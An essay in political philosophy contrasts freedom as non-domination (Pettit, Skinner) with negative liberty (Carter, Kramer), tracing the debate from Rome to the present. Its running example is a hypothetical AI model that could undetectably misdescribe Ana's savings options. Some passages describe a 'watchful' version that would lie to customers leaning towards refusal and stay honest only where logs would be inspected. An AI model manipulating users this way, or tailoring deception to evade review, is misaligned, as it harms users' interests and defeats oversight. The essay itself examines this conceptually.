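# Freedom as Non-Domination and the Unused Power to Redirect Someone's Choice

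## The question: a choice that could have been steered but was not

Freedom as non-domination is the view that a person is unfree whenever someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in that person's choices, whether or not the holder ever uses it. Philosophers call it the republican view of freedom, after the Roman republic and the later European writers who took up Roman ideas. Its standard example is a slave with a kindly master.

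The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives roughly this example. The law lets a master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, so he could whip them on a whim. But this master means well and mostly leaves them alone. The question is whether the slaves are free.

If freedom is *negative liberty*, meaning here the absence of actual interference by other people, then the slaves of a kind master have a fair amount of it, and more than the slaves of a brutal one. Republican theorists answer that the kind master's slaves are still unfree, though his kindness makes their lives better. A slave who spends the afternoon as he likes does so because his master lets him, and his master can stop him at any moment.

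Republicans think the negative-liberty answer has an odd implication. Suppose a slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, and so suffers less interference each year. By the negative-liberty measure, he is becoming freer. He is certainly better off, but "freer" seems a strange word for what he has gained by learning to please. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote in 1855 that he hated slavery itself, "not its mere incidents". This is strong testimony about where the wrong lay, but it doesn't settle whether the wrong should be called "unfreedom", since someone who measures freedom by interference can condemn slavery just as strongly on other grounds.

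Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, warns that talk of "benevolent" masters fits poorly with the reality of chattel slavery. Owners bought, sold and killed people at will and stripped them of family and identity, and dependence was not the worst harm they suffered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) avoids the words "master" and "slave" altogether because they began as the slaveholders' way of seeing things. Philosophers keep the example of the kindly master because it removes the ill-treatment and lets them ask whether anything is still wrong with the slave's freedom. But the example doesn't isolate the master's unused power, because the slave is also somebody's property. A reader who feels sure that the slave is unfree may be responding to that.

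### Which freedom, and some terms

The kindly master raises a question about *social freedom*, which concerns how one person stands to others, rather than about free will. Whether human choices are the product of prior causes is a question about everyone alike, and the slave has as much or as little free will as his master. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) also sets aside what he calls ethical freedom, which people lose through weakness of will. A smoker who cannot quit may lack ethical freedom even when no one else is involved.

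A few words will do a lot of work from here on, and most of them are close to Pettit's usage.

*Interference* means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a penalised version, or misrepresenting it by deception or manipulation. If a customer is deciding whether to move her savings out of a bank, the bank would interfere by refusing to release the money, adding an exit fee, or falsely telling her that the rival account has closed. The lie leaves every option in place, but it is still interference because it makes her misunderstand the options she is choosing between.

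A *power* to interfere is just the ability to interfere. People have powers they never use and some they would be ashamed to use. A *power to redirect* is the ability to change which option someone picks by interfering, particularly by misrepresenting the options.

The word *control* can be confusing because this literature applies it both to a person's choices and to the power to interfere with them. A master has *standby control* over a slave's choices even when he does nothing, because he could interfere at will. The slave has no control over the master's power. A power is *uncontrolled* when its holder does not exercise it on terms set by the person subject to it, or by others acting for that person. *Domination* is being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it.

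To *consent* is to give someone permission to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. For example, surgery without the patient's consent is assault. Consent normally fails if the person did not understand what was being offered, or if the party asking lied or made threats. These are all facts about the actual exchange. It is much less clear whether consent can also fail because of something the asking party *could* have done but did not.

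### From Rome to the 1990s

The historian Quentin Skinner has done much to recover the history of the republican view. His 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty* traces it to the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, which divides all people into the free and the slaves and describes a slave as someone subject, contrary to nature, to another's dominion. A free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right. The Roman historians Livy, Sallust and Tacitus applied the same contrast to politics.

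The Romans may not have fully shared the modern view. Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome* (2025), points out that Roman jurists opposed liberty to *dominium*, ownership. A grown son with a living father was instead under *potestas*, a severe power. His father owned whatever he earned and had a right of life and death over the household. Yet the son counted as free and could hold the highest offices. In 215 BC a consul let his attendant order the consul's father off his horse, and the father obeyed and praised his son for it. Roman historians used "servitude" more loosely, for anyone who lived at another's will. But on Arena's reading, Roman law treated being owned as what makes a person unfree, and it left many free Romans under a power at home that they could not check. This gives some historical support to the worry that the intuition about the kindly master may depend on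 ownership.

English translations of the Roman historians appeared between 1591, when Henry Savile published his Tacitus, and 1608, when Thomas Heywood published his Sallust. Members of Parliament soon used these histories to argue against the crown. Charles I had forced his subjects to lend him money and imprisoned some of them without showing cause, and Parliament protested in the Petition of Right of 1628. Skinner argues that the king's critics objected even more to the view of rights behind these acts. They held that if the king may take away a liberty whenever he judges fit, his subjects hold it only as a licence, and that people who hold all their liberties by licence live in servitude even if the king leaves them alone. Algernon Sidney's *Discourses*, published in 1698, defines liberty as "independency upon the Will of another".

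Thomas Hobbes had already given the opposite answer, defining liberty as the absence of external impediments. Skinner reads that definition as a deliberate attack on the parliamentary writers. It long remained a minority view. An exchange during the American crisis then covered, in brief, most of what was debated later.

Richard Price, who supported the American colonists, argued in 1776 that a people subject to a legislature it has no part in choosing is enslaved. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, replied the same year in *Some Observations on Liberty*. Wesley conceded that King and Parliament could take away the colonists' lives and goods, but said that the colonists were free until this happened. "I am free now, whatever I may be by and by," he wrote, just as a man has money today even if someone may take it from him tomorrow. Price answered in *Additional Observations on the Nature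 and Value of Civil Liberty* (1777) that people under the power of masters are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated", because what they enjoy is an indulgence that the master can withdraw.

Price and Wesley agreed that their dispute was about civil liberty. Price distinguished it from the liberty that all agents have as agents, which Wesley thought so irrelevant that he complained about Price mentioning it. They disagreed over Wesley's comparison with a man's money. The comparison works if the coins are the man's own and a thief might take them, but less well if someone else is entitled to collect them at any time, because they may then only ever have been on loan.

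By the early nineteenth century Wesley's side had won. Skinner, in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), attributes this to fear of democracy. The American and French revolutionaries had justified themselves in the language of independence, and conservatives in Britain needed a way to discredit it. Wesley's tract fits that explanation fairly well. In it he asks by what right Price excludes women, or men with less than forty shillings a year, if every free agent has a right to choose their governors. Wesley meant this as a refutation. Pettit's account, which McBride (2015) summarises in *Freedom as non-domination*, is somewhat different. On this account, Jeremy Bentham liked negative liberty because it required little, so that servants could have it as well as masters, whereas independence for everyone would have meant the end of masters. The two accounts are compatible. In both, the older ideal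 lost ground because of what extending it to everyone would have required, which does not show that it was confused.

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* gave the winning view its modern name, negative liberty. Berlin contrasted it with "positive" liberty, or self-mastery, and his scheme had no separate place for a master's unused power. Skinner's historical work and Pettit's philosophy revived the older view. The two gave a seminar together at the Australian National University in 1994, which Skinner remembers as a crucial moment. Pettit's *Republicanism* followed in 1997 and Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* in 1998. They disagree on labels, and Skinner notes that the older writers seldom spoke of non-domination and that few of them called themselves republicans. But both hold the central claim, as Skinner put it in an interview with the Stanford Humanities Center,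 that you are already unfree if you have a master, even one who never interferes.

### Ana's yes

Masters and kings are easy cases in one respect, because everyone can see their power. The next case is harder and uses stipulated numbers to make its structure clear.

An AI assistant asks Ana whether it may manage her savings. If it tells her the terms plainly, she will say yes with probability 0.6. It could also misdescribe her alternatives in ways she would not detect. One set of misdescriptions would raise the probability of a yes to 0.95, and another would lower it to 0.10. The assistant tells her the terms plainly, without misdescribing her alternatives, and she says yes.

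| What the assistant tells Ana | Probability that she says yes (stipulated) |
|---|---|
| The plain terms (what actually happens) | 0.60 |
| A misdescription that favours yes | 0.95 |
| A misdescription that favours no | 0.10 |

Suppose a hundred people are in Ana's position, and each has a fixed answer to each way of describing the choice. When told plainly, 60 of them say yes. Only 10 say yes under the discouraging misdescription, so at least 50 of those 60 would have switched to no. Ana is one of the 60, so the probability that the assistant could have got her to refuse is at least five in six. The encouraging misdescription raises the number who say yes to 95, which means at least 35 of the 40 who refuse when told plainly would have switched to yes. Therefore, whichever answer Ana was inclined to give, the assistant could probably have got the other one.

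Yet her consent passes the ordinary tests. She understood the terms, and nobody lied to her or threatened her. A recording of the conversation would look the same if the assistant had been incapable of deceiving her.

Her position differs from the slave's in ways that may matter. Nobody owns Ana, and she can close the application. The assistant's power, as described, covers one decision, while the master's covers everything the slave does. Ana also may not know about the assistant's power. Tacitus describes Roman senators grovelling before the emperor Tiberius although, as Skinner notes, no one had threatened them, because knowing that they depended on him was enough. If Ana doesn't know about the power, it can't change her behaviour in this way, so if she is unfree, its existence alone must make her so. The example also leaves open whether anyone else could catch the assistant in a misdescription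 and undo the result, which matters a great deal on the republican view.

We can ask whether Ana was free in saying yes, and whether her yes gives the assistant the permission it seems to give. Answering one question does not automatically answer the other. If the republicans are right, a tenant whose landlord can evict her at will is unfree in her dealings with him. But he is not trespassing when she asks him in to fix the boiler.

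## The republican view: an uncontrolled power is enough to make a choice unfree

A republican would say that Ana was unfree when she said yes, unless someone other than the assistant controlled what it could tell her. The assistant told her the truth, but it could have lied without her noticing, so she understood the terms correctly only because it did not mislead her. Many people find this verdict excessive. The case for it starts from Pettit's account of domination, which he has reworded over the years.

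### What "uncontrolled" means

Capasso's *Manipulation as digital invasion* sets out Pettit's definition from *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another if it has an arbitrary power to interfere in some choice that the other is in a position to make. Because the definition refers to particular choices, domination can be limited to particular areas of life. A landlord may dominate a tenant over where she lives but have no power over how she votes.

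In the 1997 book, a power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. But English speakers tend to hear "arbitrary" as "capricious", and a bank can hold arbitrary power in the book's sense even if it consistently applies a written rule to customers who had no say in it. They also tend to hear the word as "wrongful", which threatens to make the theory circular. If only wrongful powers dominate, we have to decide which powers are wrongful before we can tell who is unfree, so the unfreedom can't be what makes those powers wrong.

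According to Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium*, Pettit introduced the idea of control in 2008 and 2012 to answer liberal critics and to explain, without relying on a moral judgement, how interference could occur without domination. By 2012 he had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". On the later view, as Simpson (2017) summarises it in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a power is controlled if its holder can use it only on terms that the affected person imposes.

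Simpson illustrates this with a drinks cabinet. I want to drink less, so I give you the key and make you promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When I ask for it tonight and you refuse, you interfere with my choice but don't dominate me, because you are following my instructions. Now suppose you make me wait the same 24 hours because I annoy you, or because you have kindly views about what is good for me. You then dominate me, even though your behaviour and my evening are the same, because your wishes rather than my instructions determine when I get the key.

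Not every republican followed Pettit here. *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012) keeps the older term "arbitrary" and reads it procedurally. On such a reading, a power stops being arbitrary when effective rules constrain it, whether or not those rules serve the subject's interests. Suppose the assistant's developer publishes and enforces strict rules about what the assistant may tell customers, but no customer helped write them. A procedural republican could say that the assistant's power over Ana is no longer arbitrary. Pettit would still want to know whether Ana, or someone acting for her, controls the rules.

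In 2024 Pettit gave a formula that makes domination a matter of degree. One agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere more or less as it pleases, with little difficulty or danger to itself. Under this formula, domination can vary in five respects, which the two running examples make easier to follow.

| What can vary | The kindly master | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
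| How congenial the holder finds interfering | He dislikes it | The example leaves this open |
| How lasting the ability is | As long as the law permits slavery | As long as Ana relies on its descriptions |
| Whether the holder uses the ability | No | No |
| The kind of interference available | Removing options, penalising them, misrepresenting them | Misrepresenting them |
| What interfering would cost the holder | Almost nothing | Little, if nobody else is checking |

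A mugger dominates a passer-by for a few minutes, while a husband whom the law favours dominates his wife for as long as they are married. Pettit is much more worried about lasting domination, which usually rests on some standing inequality. An agent that nobody can see also risks little by interfering. Capasso notes Pettit's earlier remark that online everyone "wears the ring of Gyges", the ring in Plato's *Republic* that makes its wearer invisible.

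The formula also helps Pettit answer William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher who objected in 1785 that the republican idea of liberty was all or nothing. Pettit can now say that one choice is more dominated than another. But he doesn't say how to add the five respects together, and he prefers to avoid the problem by asking whether people have the status of free persons rather than counting their free choices.

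### From the prisoner to the doorkeeper

None of this explains why an unused power should count as a loss of *freedom*. In arguing that it should, Pettit first grants that Hobbes's and Berlin's conceptions of freedom fit enough of what people ordinarily assume about it. All three philosophers hold that a hindrance reduces freedom even if it is morally right and the person welcomes it, so a deserved prison sentence still takes freedom away. But Pettit objects that their conceptions make freedom too easy to obtain, and therefore a poor standard for judging institutions.

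Hobbes had the least demanding view of freedom. He thought someone is unfree only if an obstacle stops them from doing what they want to do. A threat doesn't make someone unfree. According to *Leviathan*, a man who throws his goods overboard for fear that the ship will sink does so freely. A locked door doesn't make someone unfree either, if they have no wish to go through it.

Berlin identified the flaw in defining unfreedom as the frustration of what a person actually wants. Under that definition, a prisoner who longs to get out could become free by learning to enjoy prison life. But the prison would be unchanged, so he wouldn't have become free. Berlin concluded that every option must be open, including those the person doesn't care for, and he pictured these options as open doors.

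Pettit adds a doorkeeper, who can shut any of the open doors whenever he likes. Someone who wants to get through would be wise to flatter him, as the slave learned to please his master. If freedom only requires open doors, flattering him into keeping them open makes the person freer. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's liberation. Simpson quotes him as saying that you can't free yourself "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

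The prisoner tries to become free by changing his own preferences, while the flatterer tries to do so by changing someone else's. The three views differ on which of these changes a choice must withstand to be free.

| View | A choice is free if the person would get the option they chose … |
|---|---|
| Hobbes | given what they actually want and what others actually want |
| Berlin | whatever they had wanted, given what others actually want |
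| Pettit | whatever they had wanted, and whatever others had wanted them to do |

Pettit's argument is less secure than Berlin's, though. A prisoner who learns to like prison is still locked in, but someone who successfully flatters the doorkeeper keeps open a door that would otherwise have shut. A defender of negative liberty can therefore accept Berlin's argument about the prisoner and reject Pettit's about the doorkeeper, on the ground that flattery does make interference less likely.

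Pettit answers that the doorkeeper still decides. Flattery makes him willing to let the person through more often, but getting through still depends on his will. The question seems to be whether a person's freedom consists in which doors they can get through or in who controls the doors. The prisoner's case can't settle that, because he is badly off on both counts.

Pettit therefore needs examples in which one person has power over another and nothing ever goes wrong. He uses Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, as retold in Prospect's *Just freedom*. Her husband Torvald has enormous power over her, but he denies her nothing and doesn't interfere with her choices. Most people still hesitate to call her free. Unlike the slave, Nora is not anybody's property, so the example helps answer the worry that ownership alone explains our reaction to the kindly master. The answer is only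 partial, because a nineteenth-century wife had many other legal disabilities.

### Control without interference

In Pettit's sense, someone controls another person's choice if they can decide at will whether to hinder one of the options. The control is *active* if they hinder an option in advance or would hinder it once the person selected it. The kindly master's standby control involves neither. Pettit compares it to a rider who lets the horse go where it likes but keeps hold of the reins.

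By this definition a person can exercise active control without doing anything. Consider three versions of Ana's assistant:

- The *incapable* assistant has no means of deceiving her.
- The *restrained* assistant could deceive her but would not, whichever way she was leaning.
- The *watchful* assistant looks for signs that she is about to refuse, and would lie if it saw any. Ana shows none, so it tells her the truth.

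All three assistants could have the same conversation with Ana, word for word, but hardly anyone would say that the watchful one left her choice alone. Berlin could object to it as readily as Pettit does, because an option that would close as soon as Ana tried to take it was never open. Berlin and Pettit disagree about the restrained assistant. Berlin would have to group it with the incapable one, since Ana could have refused in both cases, whereas Pettit says it has standby control.

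If standby control takes away freedom, it is hard to see how the holder's good character could restore it. A person may be convinced that interfering is wrong and still be able to do it, out of weakness, malice or a change of heart. Pettit therefore holds that only "external checks that remove or replace the interference option", or checks that keep the holder from seeing interference as an option, can end domination. External checks change the would-be interferer's options much as interference changes the victim's. For example, a locked cabinet removes the option of taking what is inside, and a fine replaces it with a more expensive one.

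Simpson points out that Pettit can't easily give this requirement up. If a restraint inside the holder's own will were sufficient, the kindly master would satisfy it and his slaves would be free, and the theory would lose its main example. (Simpson then argues that no society could meet the requirement, because people can always combine against one of their number.)

In 2008, however, Pettit allowed that an internal restraint could count if it was disabling, as a phobia is. In his 2024 formula, the extent of domination can also vary with how congenial the power holder finds intrusion. This seems to conflict with the claim that a master's kindness leaves the slave just as unfree, since kind people find cruelty uncongenial. The two are compatible if Pettit means a reluctance that makes someone less able to interfere, rather than less willing. But people often can't tell whether they are unable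 or just unwilling to do something, let alone judge this in others.

### Skinner on dependence

In *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), Skinner reaches the same conclusion by way of dependence. He generalises the complaint that subjects hold their liberties only by the king's licence, arguing that anyone who depends on someone else's goodwill to enjoy their rights is already unfree.

*Hobbes and Republican Liberty* (2008) presents Hobbes as the most formidable enemy of this idea. In a line Laborde quotes, Hobbes held that "whether a commonweal be monarchical or popular, the freedom is still the same". This is quite reasonable if liberty is the absence of obstacles, since a king and a popular assembly might pass identical laws and so put identical obstacles in their subjects' way. Skinner's republicans replied that the freedom would differ even if the obstacles were identical, because the king's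 subjects are at the mercy of one man who could change the laws tomorrow without asking them.

Skinner extends this history to eighteenth-century England in *Liberty as Independence* (2025), with sections on "the persistence of dependence" and "the spirit of servility". He uses pamphlets and satirical novels to show that many people, including women and servants, still lived at someone else's discretion, although the governing Whigs often called England the freest country in the world. Women writers such as Mary Astell and Sarah Chapone applied the argument to marriage and denounced wives' submission to their husbands.

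Dependence produces the spirit of servility in people who are aware of it. An employee whose employer may dismiss her at will has a reason to avoid displeasing him, even if he has never threatened anyone. So she rules out in advance anything that might displease him, such as reporting a broken guard rail. Someone looking for interference would find none, and the employee might even be cheerful. In Laborde's summary of Skinner, people in this position develop habits of deference, sycophancy and timidity, and merely knowing that they are subject to someone limits their freedom, however that person behaves.

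This conflates a claim about what dependence is with a claim about what it causes. Grovelling senators and silent employees are good evidence that people who know they are dependent censor themselves, but not that someone unaware of her dependence is unfree. A defender of negative liberty can accept this evidence and describe self-censorship as one more harmful effect of unequal power. Ana's case tests the claim about what dependence is, since she may not know about the assistant's power.

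Pettit's test of free status, the *eyeball test*, is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have good reason, not on how they feel. He says that someone with every legal protection who is too shy to meet anyone's gaze still counts as free, while someone without protection who defiantly stares down the master does not. Timidity is then a common symptom of domination, but domination itself consists of the facts that would make timidity reasonable.

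A modern republican should probably accept two of Laborde's criticisms of the tradition. The first is that if dependence makes people servile, it is easy to conclude that servile people are not ready for freedom, as many people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries said about Black people and about women. The view that dependence makes people servile also ignored the slave revolts. Her second criticism is that independence can't mean needing nobody. The proudly independent citizen relied on the women who had raised him and who fed him. Republicans should worry about unequal and arbitrary power, and relying on someone doesn't always give that person such power. Ana relies on the assistant for information, just as she relies on a doctor or a railway timetable, and that alone doesn't make her unfree.

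### When persuasion interferes

The assistant's power over Ana is a power to mislead her, so her choice is unfree on the republican view only if deception counts as interference. Hobbes would have denied that it does, since a lie doesn't physically block anything. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that it does. On his account, a person has an option only if they are able to take it, understand what it is, realise that they can choose it, and are right about the alternatives. If the assistant falsely reports that a rival account has closed, Ana can still open it, but she no longer has it as an option when making up her mind.

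Honest argument does nothing of the kind. It leaves Ana's options as they were and leaves her understanding of them intact or better. If she hadn't known about the rival account, a truthful mention of it would give her an option that she previously lacked. A reward doesn't interfere either, as long as she can turn it down. An offer of three months without fees leaves the old options in place and adds a new one. (Pettit treats an offer that she *can't* turn down like a penalty, even if she is glad of it.)

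It follows that a great talent for honest persuasion is not a power to interfere. A physics teacher who could talk almost any student into studying physics, by truthfully explaining what is interesting about it, doesn't dominate the students. This limit on the view is important because without it, anyone good at giving reasons would count as a master.

Selective truth is much harder to classify. Suppose the assistant says that its service has no monthly fee, but leaves out the annual one. Ana will very likely conclude that the service is free. She then misunderstands the option, so by Pettit's standard the assistant has misrepresented it, even though everything it said was true. Now suppose the assistant also mentions the annual fee, but opens and closes with the good returns. Ana understands all her options correctly, though she has thought about returns more than she otherwise would. It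 is not obvious that anyone has misrepresented anything to her.

Capasso would count much of this as manipulation. On Capasso's account, manipulators don't need to say anything false. They can use correct arguments, overwhelm a person with information, or narrow the options without explaining why, leaving the person unsure how someone has influenced them and for what purpose. Pettit calls this "forming your will in the dark". Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but Capasso rejects this definition because a skilled manipulator often works through the target's reasoning.

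One difficulty is that any summary of an investment leaves something out, and an assistant that recited every clause of the contract would make the important ones hard to find. Philosophers have no agreed theory of manipulation to appeal to here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but particular cases stay in dispute. For example, making someone feel guilty about what they would prefer to do looks manipulative, though perhaps it isn't if their preference is seriously immoral.

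Suppose that the assistant could move Ana's probability of saying yes anywhere between 0.45 and 0.75 using only true statements, by choosing what to emphasise and what to omit, and that engineers then make it unable to state a falsehood. If selective truth never counts as interference, the engineers have removed all of the assistant's power to interfere with her. If it always counts, the assistant can still interfere across a range of 0.30, and every salesman and every friend with an opinion has some power to interfere too. Neither answer is attractive, but Pettit's account of what it is to have an option suggests one in between, on which selective truth interferes when it leaves the person wrong about what an option is or whether it is available.

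Capasso's own way out is to stop asking only whether an influence is manipulative. For Capasso manipulation is one kind of interference, and it becomes domination when the person affected has no control over it. Capasso applies this to digital nudges, which are features of a screen's design that steer users without forbidding anything. A nudge dominates if it meets at least one of four conditions:

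1. It does not track the user's interests.
2. It turns options the user values into distorted ones.
3. It exposes the user to misrepresentation that the user does not control.
4. It gives the user no way to check it and counter it.

Many writers on nudging think transparency is what separates an acceptable nudge from manipulation. Capasso disagrees, and holds that users are protected when someone can detect and contest a covert influence, or when the influence is difficult or costly to carry out.

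The list is somewhat untidy. The condition about interests follows Pettit's 1997 definition, and an influence that served Ana's interests perfectly would not count as dominating under it. But meeting any one condition is enough for domination, so a benevolent nudge that she had no means of countering would still dominate her. For a republican that is the right result, since such a nudge is like a kindly master. This also makes it less important whether the assistant's wording was emphasis or slight manipulation, if Ana can get a second opinion and reverse her decision. Ana's original case isn't borderline, because the misdescriptions in it are plain falsehoods.

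### Predicting a choice

On Pettit's definition, being able to predict a person's choices does not by itself give someone power over that person. Suppose Ana's sister knows her well enough to be confident that she will say yes, but is abroad and can't reach her before she decides. However accurate her prediction is, the sister can't remove, penalise or misrepresent any of Ana's options, so she has no power to interfere and doesn't dominate Ana.

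Conversely, a clerk who can shred Ana's signed form has power over her choice, even without knowing what she wrote on it.

Prediction matters because it adds to a power that somebody already has. Suppose forty other customers would all refuse the assistant's service if they heard the plain terms. Twenty would change their minds if it told them falsely that their present bank was in trouble, and the other twenty would if it lied about their present bank's fees. Each lie works only on its own group, and the assistant has time for one lie per customer. If it can't tell the customers apart and picks a lie at random, it will win over twenty of them on average. If it can predict perfectly which lie will work on whom, it will win over all forty, twice as many with the same lies.

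Prediction can also hide control. Of the hundred people in Ana's position, 60 say yes when they hear the plain terms. A watchful assistant that predicted perfectly would tell those 60 the truth and lie only to the other 40. It would still be actively controlling the choice of the 60, in the sense that it would have lied to any of them who had been going to refuse. Someone who studied only those 60 conversations would find nothing wrong, because the assistant would have been completely honest in all of them.

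Timing is a more awkward case. An assistant might predict that Ana will say yes on Friday evening and no on Monday morning, and so ask her on Friday. It removes no option and says nothing false, so it doesn't seem to interfere by Pettit's definition. Capasso would be more likely to object, because Ana doesn't know why the assistant asked her then. Anyone who shares that concern has a reason to want a wider definition of interference than Pettit's.

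### The verdict on Ana

Ana was in a position to say yes or no to the assistant. The assistant had the power to misdescribe her alternatives, and doing so would have been interference. If neither Ana nor anyone acting for her controlled that power, then on the republican view the assistant dominated her in this choice and she was unfree in making it, even though it told her only the truth.

The assistant's power over Ana's choice was 0.85, the difference between the probabilities of a yes under its two misdescriptions (0.95 and 0.10). The 0.60 probability under the plain terms doesn't enter into the calculation. This is why republicans think the assistant's restraint changes so little. Telling the truth settled which of the three descriptions Ana heard, but the other two remained available and would have had the same effects. For the incapable assistant the difference is zero, because it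 can give her only the plain terms.

Of the hundred people, at least 85 would say yes to the encouraging misdescription and no to the discouraging one, so the assistant could have got either answer from them. It couldn't choose the answers of the rest, at most 15 people, such as those who would refuse whatever they heard. Pettit can't call even these people free, because he holds that hindering an option interferes with a choice even if the person had no inclination to take it. By the same reasoning, a lie interferes with someone whose answer it fails to change. The assistant therefore has the power to interfere with all hundred people and to redirect at least 85 of them. The range of 0.85 measures the power to redirect, which Pettit's formula doesn't include. He also doesn't say how large a shift in probability a power must be able to produce before it makes someone unfree.

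Ana can still be a free person even though this choice was unfree, because her status depends on how well she is protected across all the basic liberties that every free person needs. Pettit includes the freedom to own and trade property among those liberties, so Ana's savings are a serious matter, but this was only one decision about one liberty.

The verdict also depends on nobody controlling the assistant. If an independent body reads the conversations and can catch a misdescription and reverse its effects, the assistant can no longer redirect Ana at will, even if its software is unchanged. If its developers removed its ability to misdescribe the accounts, republicans would also count Ana as freer, though she would hear the same words and give the same answer.

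## The negative-liberty view: an unused power matters only for what it makes likely

Many defenders of negative liberty would say that Ana lost almost no freedom if the assistant was very unlikely to lie to her. They agree with republicans that people can lose freedom before anyone interferes with them, and that a kind master's slaves are less free than other people. But they explain the slaves' loss of freedom by what the master may well do later. On their view, even a great power takes away almost no freedom if its holder is almost certain never to use it.

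### Counting what people can still do

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, starts from the narrow definition that a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. A neighbour who builds a wall too high to climb makes people unfree to enter his garden. If people could climb the wall, even with huge effort, they would be free to enter, even if he credibly threatened to kill anyone who entered. Carter calls this "pure" negative freedom.

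Carter defends the counterintuitive verdict on the death threat by comparing threats with offers, since both work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally keep a driver out of it more reliably than a $10 fine. So if the fine takes away her freedom to park there, the offer must too, but most liberals don't think offers make anyone less free.

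A death threat does reduce freedom on Carter's account, though in a different way. He distinguishes a *specific* freedom, such as the freedom to leave a room in ten minutes' time, from *overall* freedom, which is how free someone is on the whole and depends on which combinations of actions they can perform. When a bandit demands "your money or your life", his victim could keep her money or walk away, but not both, because he would shoot her. She has lost that combination even if she hands over the money and he never fires. She would also have lost it if he had said nothing and she had guessed what he would do.

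Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, defends a closely related view. He holds that a person is free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. A person is unfree to do something if they would be able to do it without someone else's actions or *dispositions* to act preventing them, even if they never try to do it. (A man who can't run a mile in under three minutes is neither free nor unfree to do so, since nobody is stopping him.) The bandit restricts his victim before he does anything, because he is disposed to shoot. Someone who could shoot but wouldn't doesn't restrict anyone under this definition, whereas Pettit's definition of domination requires only the ability.

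We rarely know for certain what people are disposed to do, so Carter uses probabilities. He thinks it would be very odd to call two people equally free if there is a 99 percent chance that others will stop one of them and only a 1 percent chance that they will stop the other. He therefore takes each combination of actions, asks how likely others would be to stop the person if she tried to perform it, and adds up the probabilities. The total is the person's *expected preclusion*, and the higher it is, the less free she is.

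Suppose a visitor to Pettit's doorkeeper might insult him in the morning, go through the door in the afternoon, or do both. Suppose also that the doorkeeper never shuts the door on a polite visitor and that nobody else interferes.

| Doorkeeper | Chance that he shuts the door on a visitor who has insulted him | Expected preclusion | Combinations open, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no means of shutting the door | 0 | 0 | 3 |
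| Vindictive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Easygoing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.99 |

The easygoing doorkeeper can shut the door as easily as the vindictive one. But on Carter's view, the visitor is almost as free with him as with a doorkeeper who couldn't shut it.

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reached a similar position in *Freedom from Fear* (2007). Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their opening example, in which homeowners want to paint their house white but a city ordinance forbids it. The owners' freedom suffers well before a constable comes to arrest them, so freedom can't depend only on actual interference. But Goodin and Jackson also think it would be premature to be afraid whenever a constable might *possibly* appear. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action".

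Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that liberals ask how likely interference would be if the person *attempted* the action. An employee may have almost no chance of losing her job precisely because she never reports the broken guard rail. But if her employer would probably sack her for reporting it, then on this view she has lost freedom, even if she never thinks of reporting it.

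This also lets the liberal object to the watchful assistant. There was no chance that it would lie given that Ana was going to say yes, but it would almost certainly have lied if she had leaned towards no. The restrained assistant was very unlikely to lie either way.

### Whether a lie takes away freedom

Carter himself wouldn't object to the watchful assistant on these grounds, because he thinks most lies take away no freedom. His test is whether a person who tried her best to do something would fail because of what others had done. Suppose one person can leave a room only by typing a 200-digit code that nobody has told her. She would very probably fail, so she is unfree to leave. Another person believes someone has locked her in, but the door is unlocked. She would get out if she tried the handle, so she is free to leave.

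In Carter's terms, the first person doesn't know *how* to leave, while the second doesn't know *that* she can, and only the first kind of ignorance makes someone unfree. If the assistant withheld a transfer code that Ana needed to move her savings, she would be unfree to move them. But if it told her falsely that the rival account had closed, she would still be free to open that account, since the bank would let her in if she applied. On Carter's view, then, Ana would have been free to refuse even if the assistant had been *certain* to lie to her.

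Carter also distinguishes being free to do something from doing it *freely*, which might soften this. The bandit's victim is free to refuse, but she doesn't hand over her money freely. Perhaps a deceived Ana would likewise be free to refuse but would not say yes freely. But the definitions of acting unfreely that Carter cites refer to fear of a sanction or to having no acceptable alternative, and neither fits someone who cheerfully agrees because of a lie. One would need a further definition to cover deception.

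A lie does count as interference on Pettit's definition, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts credible threats. A defender of negative liberty can accept this definition and still hold that a possible interference matters only in proportion to its probability. Holding both gives the negative-liberty view its best chance of handling Ana's case. With Carter's definition, the disagreement over her would mostly be about lies, and we would learn little from it about unused powers.

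### The chance that the assistant lies to Ana

Let *q* be the probability that the assistant gives Ana the misdescription that favours yes, whichever way she is leaning. For now, assume that it never uses the one that favours no. Ana says yes with probability 0.6 if she hears the plain terms and 0.95 if she hears the misdescription, so overall she says yes with probability

0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.95*q* = 0.6 + 0.35*q*.

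| Chance of a lie (*q*) | Probability that Ana says yes | Range between the two misdescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6000 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.6035 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.6350 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.85 |

At *q* = 0.01, the possibility of a lie raises the probability of a yes by about a third of a percentage point. Someone who judges a power by what it makes likely would say this one hardly matters to Ana. The last column is the same in every row, including the first, where the assistant never lies.

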